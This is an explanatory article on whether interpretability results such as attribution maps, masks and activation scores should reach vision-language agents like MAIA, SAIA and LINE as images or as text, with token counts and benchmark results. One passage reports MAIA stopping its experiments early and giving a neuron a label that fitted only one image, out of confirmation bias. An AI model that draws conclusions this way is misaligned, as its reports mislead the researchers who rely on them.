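# Showing interpretability results to vision-language agents as images or as text

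## How interpretability results reach a vision-language agent

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, such as which parts of an input it relied on for an answer, what a given neuron responds to, and how one internal step leads to the next. For most of the field's history, people ran the experiments and looked at the results, many of which are pictures because people read pictures quickly. AI agents now do part of this work. An agent is a model that calls tools, receives their results and decides what to do next. MAIA, for example, is an agent that runs image experiments on vision models. Many such agents are built on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. A VLM can receive a result as a picture, as numbers in text, or as both, so whoever builds the agent's tools has to choose the format.

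### A map of 24 by 24 numbers

Take an image classifier that labels a photograph "golden retriever". The dog stands on a lawn with a tennis ball at its feet, and an agent has to find out whether the classifier relied on the dog or on the ball. The classifier is the *subject model*, the model under study, as distinct from the agent that studies it. (An *explainer* is a model with a narrower job: it writes a description of one feature or neuron in the subject model.)

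The classifier divides a 336×336-pixel image into a 24×24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels square. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports the same grid for LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open VLM. The agent has run an attribution method and obtained an *attribution map*, a set of 576 scores that each measure how much one patch contributed to the label. A *heatmap* is a picture of this map in which colour represents the score.

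Methods differ in how they arrive at the score. One large family, which Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, survey, works by perturbation: change a part of the image and measure how far the prediction moves. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, looked inside the model instead. They asked LLaVA questions such as "What is the color of the dog?" and scored each position $p$ in the input by

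$$S_p = \log p(b \mid h + v_p) - \log p(b \mid h)$$

where $b$ is the answer, $h$ is the internal vector from which the model is about to predict, and $v_p$ is what one attention head adds to that vector from position $p$. A high score means that the contribution from that position made the answer more likely. They laid the scores over the photographs as heatmaps, went through 200 randomly chosen examples case by case, and found that the highest scores fell on the animals (on the head, in the dog's case). Going through 200 heatmaps case by case is exactly the sort of job one would like to give to an agent.

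Another common kind of result is the *attribution plot*, a chart of scores for things that have no position in an image. It might show bars for the twenty neurons that contributed most to an output, or a line that follows a score from layer to layer. The chart is drawn from a short list of labels and numbers, so little is lost if the agent gets the list instead.

A *feature* is a neuron, or a direction in a model's internal activations, that responds to some property of the input. Its *activation* is a number measuring how strongly it responds. Researchers often extract features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network trained to split a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with 8,192 features each. A *feature visualization* is an image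 made by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the chosen feature's activation is as high as possible. An *exemplar* is a real image from a dataset that activates the feature strongly. Neither has a usable numerical form, since a 448×448 colour image contains 602,112 values. The only short text that could replace either image is a description, which is what the agent is supposed to produce.

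So the choice between image and text is wide open only for the map, where both forms are practical and both lose something.

### What happens to a picture

Language models take their input in units called tokens, and a VLM has to turn a picture into tokens first. InternVL3, an open family of VLMs that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3*, introduced, does it with a vision encoder, a small two-layer network and a language model in a row. The input is a tile of 448×448 pixels. The encoder cuts it into 14-pixel patches, 32 to a side, and produces one vector for each of the 1,024 patches. The model then merges every 2×2 block of vectors into one, which leaves 16×16 = 256. The small network converts these to the format of the language model's own word vectors, and the language model receives them in sequence next to the text. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) has the general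 formula: a tile of $H \times W$ pixels with patch size $P$ and merging factor $D$ yields

$$N = \frac{HW}{D^2P^2}$$

tokens, here $448^2 / (2^2 \cdot 14^2) = 256$.

The language model receives image tokens one after another, just as it receives text tokens. InternVL3 numbers both in a single sequence of positions, which increases by 1 for each text token and by a smaller step δ for each image token. This step can be as small as 1/256, in which case a whole tile advances the position by 1, as much as a single text token. Images still have an advantage over text because the encoder lets every patch in a tile draw on every other patch before the language model is involved, so an image token can already carry information about the patches around it.

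That holds within a tile. InternVL models cut a larger image into several tiles, add a reduced copy of the whole image as an extra tile, and encode each tile separately. In the setup of *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), an image can take up to 13 tiles, or 3,328 tokens. If the border between two tiles runs through the dog's head, the encoder processes the halves separately and the language model has to join them.

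If the 24×24 map fills one tile, each cell is 18.7 pixels wide. Each token is 28 pixels wide, so it covers 2.25 cells on average, and most token borders don't line up with cell borders. Many tokens will therefore blend a hot cell with a cold one. A larger picture fixes this, but no choice of colours does. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL, another open family, also uses tokens 28 pixels wide. A map drawn at 672×672 pixels therefore gives it one token per cell, or 576 in all. Qwen3-VL's tokens are 32 pixels wide, so the matching size is 768×768. InternVL3 works in whole tiles and cannot match the cells one to one. At 896×896 pixels, it would use 1,280 tokens for four tiles and the reduced copy, and the tile borders would fall exactly between the twelfth and thirteenth cells.

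An image token is a vector of up to several thousand numbers, so 256 of them have plenty of room for 576 scores in principle. Whether the scores survive this processing in practice has to be tested. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of test. The VLM gets an image of a grid of solid-coloured cells, with a key from colours to integers, and must copy the grid out as a matrix.

### What happens to numbers

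The alternative is *text serialization*, which means writing the result out as text, in a table, a list of coordinates and values, or JSON. A tokenizer then splits the characters into text tokens, and the number of tokens depends on how it treats digits. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 group up to three digits into a token and give the decimal point its own, while Gemini 2.5 Pro makes every digit a separate token. Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer, but the paper still reports a token count for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 12 tokens for the expression 922,436.38 + 4,359, more than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 but fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

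Assume, then, that every score lies between 0 and 1, that the agent rounds it to two decimals, and that one comma or line break follows it. With grouped digits, 0.37 becomes "0", the point, "37" and the separator: four tokens, or 2,304 for the map. With single digits it is five tokens, or 2,880. Two to three thousand is therefore a fair round figure, against 256 for the picture in InternVL3. (Most InternVL3 models have a Qwen2.5 language model inside, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the families with single-digit tokens, so within that one VLM the ratio is about eleven to one.)

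The result depends heavily on this assumption. Many attribution methods also give negative scores, and a minus sign adds another token. *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025) gives the example of −32.7914, which becomes a minus sign, "32", a point, "791" and "4". Unrounded output takes even more tokens. At seven decimals, the map needs about 3,500 tokens if the tokenizer groups digits and 5,760 if it splits them individually. Large arrays cause a worse problem, because NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays, abbreviates any array of more than 1,000 values when it prints. It prints a 24×24 map in full but shows only the corners of a 32×32 map, with dots in place of the other values.

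People who feed time series to language models have found several ways to use fewer tokens. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) drops the decimal point, which is redundant once every number has the same precision. *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) rescales everything to two-digit integers from 00 to 99, and *TOKON* (2025) maps each value to an integer that the tokenizer holds as a single token. A score written as "37" takes two tokens including its separator, or three if the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the whole map takes 1,152 or 1,728 tokens.

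Splitting a number into fewer tokens does not necessarily help a model read it. Reddy and colleagues found in a regression that more tokens per digit was associated with lower arithmetic accuracy, but they were comparing numeral scripts from around the world. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites earlier work in which grouping digits in threes from left to right hurt arithmetic and using single digits helped. Both findings concern arithmetic, so they are weak evidence about scores like 0.37, which a model mostly has to compare and locate.

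### What commercial models count

The main commercial developers publish their rules for counting image tokens, and the rules differ enough to change the comparison between images and text. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, sets one token per 28×28-pixel patch for Claude. OpenAI counts 32×32-pixel patches for GPT-6 Astra and multiplies the total by 1.2. For the older GPT-4o, it uses a base number of tokens plus a fixed number per 512-pixel square. Google's *Media resolution* guide lets the developer choose an approximate number of tokens per image instead of giving a patch size. The counts below are calculated from these rules.

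| Model | Rule | 448×448 image | 768×768 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | one token per 28×28-pixel patch | 256 | 784 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32×32-pixel patches, times 1.2 | 236 | 692 |
| GPT-4o (high detail) | 85, plus 170 per 512-pixel square | 255 | 765 |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 by setting | 1,120 (default) | 1,120 (default) |

For a single small map, the picture uses fewer tokens than the grid of numbers in nearly every case, though at Gemini's highest setting it uses about as many. The gap widens as a result grows, because extra values add text tokens while a picture of fixed size uses the same number. At the $4 per million input tokens that Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5.5, the 448×448 picture costs a tenth of a cent and 2,500 tokens of numbers cost one cent. That difference is too small to matter when choosing a format for one map, but it adds up for an agent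 that works through thousands of features or keeps every earlier result in its context.

If an agent saves the array directly as an image with one pixel per cell, the image is 24 pixels wide, and the entire map becomes one token under Anthropic's rule. The file is correct but probably useless, and the guide warns of mistakes on images under 200 pixels. The tool has to enlarge the map first, drawing each cell as a flat block without smoothing.

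The developers also list weaknesses in tasks that sound much like this one. Anthropic calls Claude's localization approximate and its counts of many small objects unreliable. OpenAI warns of trouble with graphs in which colours or line styles vary, and with precise positions such as those on a chessboard. These are general cautions for customers, given without numbers, and none is specifically about heatmaps. But they are a reason to doubt that a model that describes the dog correctly will also name the right cell.

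### What each conversion throws away

The shortest text summary lists only the ten highest values and takes 40 or 50 tokens. Suppose that in one photograph all ten cells lie on the dog's head, and in another, five lie on the head and five on the ball. The two lists can be identical, even when that difference is exactly what the agent needs to know. The mean, maximum and histogram also lose location, since randomly shuffling the 576 cells changes none of them. Researchers often accept this loss when they only need to rank images. They usually pick exemplars for an SAE feature, as Ferrando and colleagues describe, by averaging the feature's activation over all positions in each image and keeping the images with the highest averages. A strong response on one patch can therefore get the same average as a faint response across the lawn.

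Listing the top ten patches by row, column and value takes 80 to 100 tokens and distinguishes the dog's head from the ball. However, the list leaves out all lower-scoring patches. If ten patches on the head score 0.90 each and 200 patches of grass score 0.30 each, the head totals 9 and the grass totals 60. The list would then point to the dog even though most of the attribution is on the grass.

A full grid has no cutoff and keeps every position, but it makes adjacency hard to see. In a grid 24 values wide, with four or five tokens per value, a cell's right-hand neighbour starts four or five tokens later, while the cell directly below starts 96 or 120 tokens later. To notice that a hot region runs downward, the model has to link tokens across that distance for each row, without a visual layout to help. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) makes the general point that text reaches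 a model as a one-dimensional sequence, so the model must infer rows and columns from the text itself, mainly from line breaks. *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization* (2026) bases its experiments on the same distinction, since a flattened matrix keeps all its entries but makes the relations between them less direct. It compares text with images on transposing a matrix, Conway's Game of Life (where each cell's next state depends on its neighbours) and a matrix factorization. It expressly does not claim that two-dimensional forms are better in general.

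*Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) tested whether giving explicit coordinates for every cell helps models solve a word search, where they must find words in a grid of letters. With the grid given as a list of (row, column, value), accuracy did not improve significantly, and models remained weak at vertical and diagonal words. This result applies only loosely to finding a hot region, which is easier because the order of the cells does not matter.

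By contrast, a heatmap keeps neighbouring cells next to each other but loses the exact values. The reader has to convert each shade back to a number, using a colour bar at the edge of the figure if there is one. The rounding itself is harmless, because a standard colour scale has 256 levels, which is finer than two decimals.

Scaling each map to its own maximum does more damage, because it hides differences in magnitude between maps. Suppose one classifier's map has a highest score of 0.90 and a second classifier's map is the same with every value divided by ten. The two heatmaps will be identical, and the agent can't tell from them that the second classifier barely used the region. By default, the Python plotting library Matplotlib stretches the colours from each map's minimum to its maximum, so a nearly flat map with scores between 0.50 and 0.52 fills the full colour range and appears to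 have structure. Both problems are easy to remedy by using one fixed scale for all maps or stating each map's minimum and maximum in text, but an agent that writes its own plotting code may not think to do either.

### Six forms for one result

These are the forms among which a tool builder can choose:

- The plain image. For an attribution map this is the heatmap alone, which contains no dog; the agent must match hot cells to a separate photograph. For an exemplar it is the photograph without any marks.
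- The *overlay*, a heatmap laid semi-transparently over the photograph. Now the dog and the scores share a picture. But each pixel is a mixture, $\alpha \cdot \text{heat} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{photo}$, so the same score looks different on pale fur and on dark grass.
- The *mask*, a version of the photograph in which the regions where a feature is not active are hidden or dimmed. Ferrando and colleagues hide every patch where the feature is inactive. Their SAEs set most activations to exactly zero, which gives a natural cut. An attribution map has some score nearly everywhere, so someone must choose a threshold, and the threshold may decide whether the ball appears at all.
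- The grid of numbers.
- Summary statistics: the maximum, the top cells with coordinates, the share of the total that falls on each object. An agent with a code tool can go further and have a few lines of code count the connected hot regions, which answers "one or two?" exactly for a given threshold. It has to think of the question first, and a picture might have suggested it.
- Image plus numbers.

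Adding ten coordinates and the map's minimum and maximum to a heatmap takes roughly a hundred more tokens than the heatmap alone and removes the scaling problem. The tool can also print each value inside its cell. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) gives some reason to expect this to help. Models from three families read filled and empty cells from images far better when the cells were shown as text characters than as squares. The gap was 34 to 54 points in F1, a score that combines how many filled cells a model found with how many of its finds were right. Those grids held only two symbols, though, and 576 two-decimal numbers need more space. At 56 pixels per cell, enough for four legible characters, the picture is 1,344 pixels wide and uses 2,304 tokens in Claude, the same as the grid of numbers in text with grouped digits.

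## Agents that study vision models through masked images and activation scores

Early interpretability agents worked without images. In 2023 Schwettmann and colleagues introduced the Automated Interpretability Agent, a language model that studied a black-box system by choosing inputs, reading the outputs and describing the system's behaviour. It explored systems only through language, which limited the experiments it could run. To study a neuron in an image classifier, which takes pixels as input, a text-only agent could ask an image generator for a dog in a bowtie and read the neuron's activation, but it could not check that the picture contained a bowtie.

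Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, removed that limit by building their agent, MAIA, on GPT-4V, a 2023 VLM from OpenAI. They described MAIA as, to their knowledge, the first multimodal agent with tools for interpreting deep networks. When MAIA tests a neuron on an image, it gets back a mask and a single number.

### One neuron, step by step

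MAIA starts with documentation for a Python library of its tools and a written task, such as describing the visual concepts that activate unit 122 in layer 4 of ResNet-152, an image classifier. MAIA writes a short Python program, an interpreter runs it, and the output goes back into MAIA's context.

MAIA often begins by using a tool that returns a neuron's exemplars, the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate it most, along with their activations. Its prompt includes instructions to summarize what the images have in common and then list several hypotheses, both general and very specific, because a neuron may respond to more than one concept.

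If a neuron's exemplars show bowties, the neuron might respond to bowties, to collars or to formal clothes in general. MAIA can have Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, draw a bowtie on a pet and another on a child, as it did in one of the published investigations, and compare the activations. It can also have a second model, InstructPix2Pix, edit a picture to replace the bowtie with a plain shirt. Editing is the more precise test because, when it works, the rest of the picture stays the same. MAIA then logs the results, because it can't use unlogged results in later experiments, and revises its hypotheses. Once it is confident, it writes a long description and a short label.

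The tools return results in different forms:

| Tool | Numbers | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `neuron` | one activation per image | each image, masked | none |
| `dataset_exemplars` | the 15 highest activations | the 15 images, masked | none |
| `text2image` | none | new images, unmasked | none |
| `edit_images` | none | originals and edited versions | the prompts and edits |
| `describe_images` | none | none | a description of each image's unmasked region |
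| `summarize_images` | none | none | what the images have in common |

For each image, the specification of `neuron` promises "the activation value of the neuron on that image, and a masked image". In the masked image the active region stands out and "the rest of the image is darkened". The number is the neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image. (The specification gives its type as an integer. That can't be literally right for the synthetic neurons described below, whose activations are confidences between 0 and 1.)

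Shaham and colleagues cut the mask at the "0.95 percentile" of the activation map, which presumably means the 95th percentile, leaving the top 5% clear. On a 24×24 map like the golden retriever's, that would be 29 cells. Every cell in the clear region looks the same, whether its activation is just above the cutoff or at the peak. The mask therefore shows only location, and the activation score gives the strength only at the peak. If two separate regions stay clear, MAIA can't tell from this output which one produced the score. It would have to edit one of them out and measure again.

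The published wording doesn't make clear whether the tool takes the top 5% of each image separately or sets one cutoff over many images. Taking the top 5% of each image leaves some region clear even when the neuron barely responds to the image, whereas a shared cutoff would leave such an image entirely dark. A later experiment on dog breeds fits a shared cutoff better, because its prompt instructs MAIA to check whether a mask is present at all.

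### Why a fresh model describes the images

By its fourth or fifth experiment, MAIA favours one hypothesis and may misread images to fit it. If it expects bowties, for example, it may take an unmasked patch of collar for a bowtie. `describe_images` guards against this by passing the masked images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments. The new instance describes the unmasked regions in text, which is returned to MAIA. `summarize_images` uses the same method to describe what a group of images has in common. Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA used these tools when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images showed complex combinations of things.

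Using a new instance of GPT-4V to describe the images keeps MAIA's hypotheses from biasing the descriptions, but it doesn't correct GPT-4V's weaknesses. If GPT-4V misreads small or heavily masked regions, the new instance will too, and MAIA will receive the mistake as a sentence with no sign of uncertainty.

The description can also replace the masked image. One could run MAIA on activations and text descriptions alone and compare its labels with those of the full system. That would be close to a direct test of image against text, although a VLM would still have to look at the images to write the descriptions.

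### How well MAIA labels neurons

The correct labels for neurons in a real network are unknown, so Shaham and colleagues tested how well each label predicted the neuron's behaviour. They compared MAIA with MILAN and with eight human interpretability experts. MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is a captioning model trained on human annotations of neurons. It describes a fixed set of exemplars in a single pass and runs no experiments. The human experts used MAIA's tools and prompt to label a quarter of the neurons. They needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for the hard ones.

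For each label, a language model wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly and seven for unrelated images. With three labels per neuron, the pool held 42 prompts. A second language model then picked the seven prompts that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. DALL-E 3 drew the images, and the researchers measured the activations. The shared pool penalizes incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and to dogs, pictures of dogs may be among the seven that fit the label "trains" least, but they will still produce high activations.

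The table gives the average activation on the images that should activate the neuron. MAIA and MILAN labelled 100 neurons in each model. DINO is a vision transformer trained without labels, and CLIP is trained to match images with text.

| Subject model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

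Most of MAIA's lead comes from the deeper layers. In the last block of ResNet-152 it scored 7.10 against MILAN's 5.41, while in the first block it scored slightly lower, 0.78 against 0.82. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to edges, colours and textures, which are hard to isolate by prompting an image generator for a scene.

The researchers built 85 *synthetic neurons* so that they would know what each one responds to. Each combines an object detector, Grounding DINO, with a segmentation model, SAM, to find a concept the researchers specify in words. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Like a real neuron, a synthetic neuron returns an activation (here, the detector's confidence) and a masked image.

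Human judges then saw the true label with two candidate descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA to MILAN in 73% of trials, the human experts to MILAN in 83%, and MAIA to the experts in 53%, which is barely above chance. The comparisons with experts include only the quarter of the neurons that the experts labelled, so the three figures do not all cover the same neurons.

These masks are also unusually helpful because they follow the object closely. SAM traces the object, and the researchers widened the outline slightly to imitate real neurons, so the clear region for the concept "tail" is shaped like a tail. Real activation maps are coarser and often include whatever is next to the object, so MAIA's success here is an upper estimate of how much a VLM can learn from a mask.

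### Removing the neurons that respond to the background

Shaham and colleagues also gave MAIA a practical task. They trained ResNet-18, a small classifier, to distinguish four dog breeds using images in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background. The test images paired the breeds with different backgrounds, so a classifier that had learned to recognize snow instead of a breed would fail on them.

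The researchers used ℓ1 regularization, a standard statistical method, to pick the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer. MAIA then experimented on each neuron and classified it as either selective for a single breed or spurious. It kept 22, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on those alone. Test accuracy rose from 0.731 for the original model to 0.837.

Part of this gain came before MAIA selected any neurons, because the 50 neurons together already reached an accuracy of 0.779. Accuracy was 0.757 with 22 neurons chosen by ℓ1 regularization and 0.705 with 22 chosen at random from the 50. MAIA's 22 neurons slightly outperformed a classifier tuned on a small balanced dataset (0.830), which MAIA never had. They did not outperform the best 22 neurons chosen with that dataset (0.865).

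The most useful comparison for the question of format used GPT-4V without experiments, so it judged neurons from precomputed exemplars, as MILAN does. The 23 neurons it kept gave an accuracy of 0.690, below the original model and about the same as a random choice of neurons. GPT-4V did far better when it could choose new images and measure the response. A breed and its background appear together in the training data, so even a model with perfect vision can't separate them using the exemplars and needs a picture of the dog against a different background.

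In this task, the image also showed whether a neuron was active. The prompt defined a neuron as active if the tool returned a region with a red outline. The software had already computed this yes-or-no result by applying a threshold, but MAIA received it as a coloured line. MAIA also received the activation as a number, but a text field reading "active: yes" would have given the result unambiguously in a few tokens.

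### Where MAIA fails

Some failures come from the image tools. Stable Diffusion is unreliable when the prompt asks for something to be missing, such as a flagpole without a flag. InstructPix2Pix sometimes removes the wrong object or changes too much of the picture. Under its specification, MAIA must therefore ask for replacements, never removals. Errors still occur, and some have led MAIA to wrong labels even though it was given the faulty image.

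MAIA also shows confirmation bias. In one investigation, it generated an underwater image that activated the neuron more than any exemplar did, then stopped experimenting and gave the neuron a label that fitted only that image. The prompt may have encouraged this by instructing MAIA to update its hypotheses only when activations exceed those of earlier experiments. Giving a single number per image also makes it easy to treat the experiments as a search for the highest score. Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision, because of this bias and because it tends to draw conclusions from small samples.

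In their ablations, Shaham and colleagues varied the source of MAIA's images. One version could use only dataset exemplars and another only generated images, and neither matched the full system on average. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 raised the score from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but not for DINO (1.98 to 1.88). Shaham and colleagues infer that the quality of the tools limits the agent more than its skill in using them. But DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, so labels that MAIA developed on DALL-E 3 images may have had an advantage.

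None of these versions replaced an image with text. The February 2025 revision of the paper still uses GPT-4V as the backbone and reports the same three ablations. MAIA is therefore good evidence that an agent can do useful work from masks and activations, but it provides no evidence that the agent needs the masks. GPT-4V is also several generations behind current models, so its mistakes may be a poor guide to what today's VLMs can get from the same images.

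### A self-reflective agent without masks

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a successor to MAIA that checks its own answers. Several of MAIA's authors also worked on SAIA. It studies a whole classifier or object detector to find out which visual attributes the model relies on to recognize something. A vase detector, for instance, may respond mainly to the flowers.

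SAIA first works much as MAIA does, generating and editing images until it reaches a conclusion. To test this conclusion, a separate language model writes ten prompts for images that contain the object and the suspected attribute, and ten for images that contain the object without it. An image generator makes the images, and the subject model scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA gets the results back and starts another round. In one case, SAIA first concluded that a model detected teddy bears in educational settings. In the test, the highest scores went to images of a child playing with a teddy bear, and SAIA refined its hypothesis. SAIA may run up to ten rounds, which cost about $3 in total, but it usually stops after two to four.

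SAIA receives the subject model's result as a confidence score and the original image, with no mask. A plausible reason for dropping the mask is that a classifier's final score is one number for the whole image, so a map would require a separate attribution method. A neuron in a convolutional network already has a value at every position, which can be used to make a mask. Because SAIA doesn't need an attribution method, it can study any model that assigns scores to images, but it isn't shown which part of the image matters. If a pedestrian detector relies on the crosswalk, SAIA has to come up with that hypothesis and test it. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) suggests that marking the region may well help a model that describes features. In an early result, heatmap overlays scored about 0.2 F1 higher than plain images.

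SAIA also has some control over the format. It sees only the images and values that it passes to a `display` function. The documentation's examples show each image with its score as a caption, but SAIA could also display only the scores. In the self-check, the format is fixed. SAIA gets ten exemplars and the twenty test images, each with its score and a grade of high, moderate or low, and the test images also come with their prompts. If SAIA misjudges a test image, it can use the prompt to check what the image should contain, and with the grades it doesn't have to decide for itself whether a score such as 0.31 is high.

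### The benchmark of 18 reliance types

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models that they had built to rely on particular attributes. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute. A bird detector that relies on beaches gives its full score to a bird on a beach and a reduced score to a bird in a forest. The 18 types of reliance cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as an open umbrella) and the age or gender of the person with it. Some models reverse a familiar stereotype, such as a detector that gives aprons higher scores when men wear them.

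A parameter α sets the strength of the reliance, with 0.9 for the strong version and 0.5 for the weak one. (The paper describes the reduced score as the full score multiplied by α. Its other statement, that a higher α means a stronger reliance, makes sense only if the multiplier is 1 − α.)

The main measure is the share of new images for which SAIA's description correctly predicts a high or low score. This share rose over the rounds of self-reflection, and SAIA ended ahead of a MILAN-style method, a MAIA-style agent and the best of ten MAIA-style agents working independently. The last comparison shows that SAIA's gain isn't simply the result of more attempts. SAIA did less well on the reversed stereotypes, though it improved there too. In the strong setting, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the true one in about 0.6 of trials against each competitor, a modest lead over the 0.5 expected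 by chance.

SAIA's lead over the MAIA-style agent was clearer on ten extra models that each relied on two attributes. Five of them required both attributes, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes for four of these five models, and the MAIA-style agent found both for none. The other five models accepted either attribute, and SAIA found both for only one of them. For the bench model in this second group, SAIA answered "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which is a reasonable guess about wooden benches but misses the beach.

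SAIA also produced new findings about widely used models, concluding that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues checked these conclusions on real photographs. Pedestrians scored 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. The differences for CLIP were far smaller. Teachers scored 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without one, and wine glasses scored 0.21 with their attribute and 0.20 without it. CLIP's scores vary within a narrow range, but a difference of 0.01 is still weak evidence of what the model relies on.

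The MAIA-style agent in this study received the same tools and the same VLM (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) as SAIA, so both worked from unmasked images. The study therefore measures the effect of self-reflection and does not compare masks with plain images either.

One smaller experiment bears on the value of images. In half of the calls to the image generator, Li and colleagues replaced SAIA's prompt with an empty string, so the generator drew something unrelated. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials, then ignored the wrong images or changed its approach. When the generator fails to follow a prompt, SAIA often edits an exemplar to produce the intended picture. An agent that received only its own prompts and the scores would have seen an unexpectedly low score for "a bird on a beach" and could easily have concluded that beaches don't matter. The experiment didn't include a text-only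 agent for comparison, but an agent can hardly identify the wrong pictures without seeing them.

### A labeller that works from words and scores

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) comes from a different group and goes back to text. It labels vision neurons with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that takes no images. The group presents LINE as a simpler and more transparent alternative to MAIA and to OpenMAIA, a 2025 version of MAIA built on open-source models.

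LINE gives the language model a scoreboard of concepts with the neuron's average activation for each. The software first runs the neuron on 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then adds the five highest-scoring class names and five random ones to the scoreboard. The language model proposes a new concept based on these scores. For example, it might propose "red fruit" if "strawberry" and "cherry" both score well. An image generator draws five pictures of the new concept, the subject model processes them, and the software adds the average activation to the scoreboard. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and LINE selects the concept with the highest score. For one neuron, the first candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and LINE eventually found "weightlifting".

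Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated the labels with AUC, which here is the probability that a picture of the labelled concept activates the neuron more than a control picture does. LINE averaged 0.95, and the best of the three other methods, CLIP-Dissect, reached 0.84. The test used the same image generator as LINE. When LINE used a different generator, its scores fell but were still the highest. A second test, on a dataset of existing images, measured the correlation between each label's similarity to an image and the neuron's activation. LINE came first again, but its average correlation was only about 0.05. The labels describe well what activates a neuron most, but by the second test's measure they predict little of its ordinary behaviour.

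So a language model with no vision can do well at a task that seems to call for pictures, but its own proposals were the best labels for only 25% of neurons on average. For the rest, the best label was an ImageNet class name, which the software could have found by sorting a list. Also, none of the three competing methods was an agent that looks at images and runs experiments. One of them, Describe-and-Dissect, has a VLM describe small crops around the active region, and it had the lowest AUC, 0.76. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to the crops, which they think are often uninterpretable to the VLM. MAIA's masks could cause a similar problem when they leave only 5% of the picture clear, though the surroundings remain faintly visible.

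LINE's failures show what its scoreboard omits. One feature responded to graduation attire, but none of the ImageNet names on the starting scoreboard were related to graduation, and the language model never found the concept. MAIA's usual first step is to look at the 15 strongest exemplars, which would probably have shown it many gowns and caps. LINE also has trouble when the generator can't draw a proposed concept, as happened with "weighted axis". A person can easily see this failure in the saved images, but the language model receives only a low score.

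## Heatmap overlays, masks and unmarked images in automated feature description

Describing the 8,192 features of a single SAE with SAIA would cost about $25,000, at about $3 a run, so researchers usually describe SAE features in one pass without experiments, as MILAN does with neurons. Software collects a feature's exemplars and marks where the feature is active on each one. An explainer, usually a VLM, looks at the marked images and writes a sentence about what they have in common, and a separate test scores the sentence.

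Suppose a feature responds to grass, and its five strongest exemplars all show dogs on lawns. If the images are unmarked, the explainer has no reason to choose grass over dogs. An overlay colours the grass and an outline surrounds it, and both keep the dogs in view. A mask hides the dogs. Because these are all pictures, comparing them can't show whether a tool should return a picture or numbers, but it does show how much a VLM's reading of a map depends on how the map was drawn.

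### Masks and overlays on the same features

Ferrando and colleagues ran this pipeline once with masks and once with overlays. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of the vision encoders in InternVL3-14B and Gemma 3, an open VLM from Google, and another on a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder. The explainer was the VLM containing the encoder, either InternVL3-14B or Gemma 3 27B. It received a feature's top five images and a prompt asking for one clear sentence about the highlighted element. In the mask version, the prompt included an instruction to ignore the pixelated look of the blocked-out patches. In the overlay version, a green tint showed how active the feature was on each patch, and the explainer had to ignore the tint in its description. The paper has no results for unmarked images.

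*Intersection over union* (IoU), one of the two scores that matter most here, tests whether a description picks out the right part of an image. A segmentation model, SAM 2, marks the region that fits the description. The IoU is the number of patches in both this region and the region where the feature is active, divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose a feature is active on 60 patches of a branch. If SAM 2 marks 100 patches for "flowering branch", 40 of which are among the 60, the IoU is 40 / (60 + 100 − 40), or 0.33. If it marks 50 patches for "bird", only two of which are among the 60, the IoU is 2/108, or about 0.02.

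*AUROC*, the same measure as the AUC in the tests of LINE, is the probability that a picture generated from the description by Stable Diffusion 3.5 activates the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph does. Chance is 0.5. The measure does not take location into account.

The table gives both scores for descriptions based on the top images.

| SAE | IoU, masks | IoU, overlays | AUROC, masks | AUROC, overlays |
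|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.723 | 0.791 |
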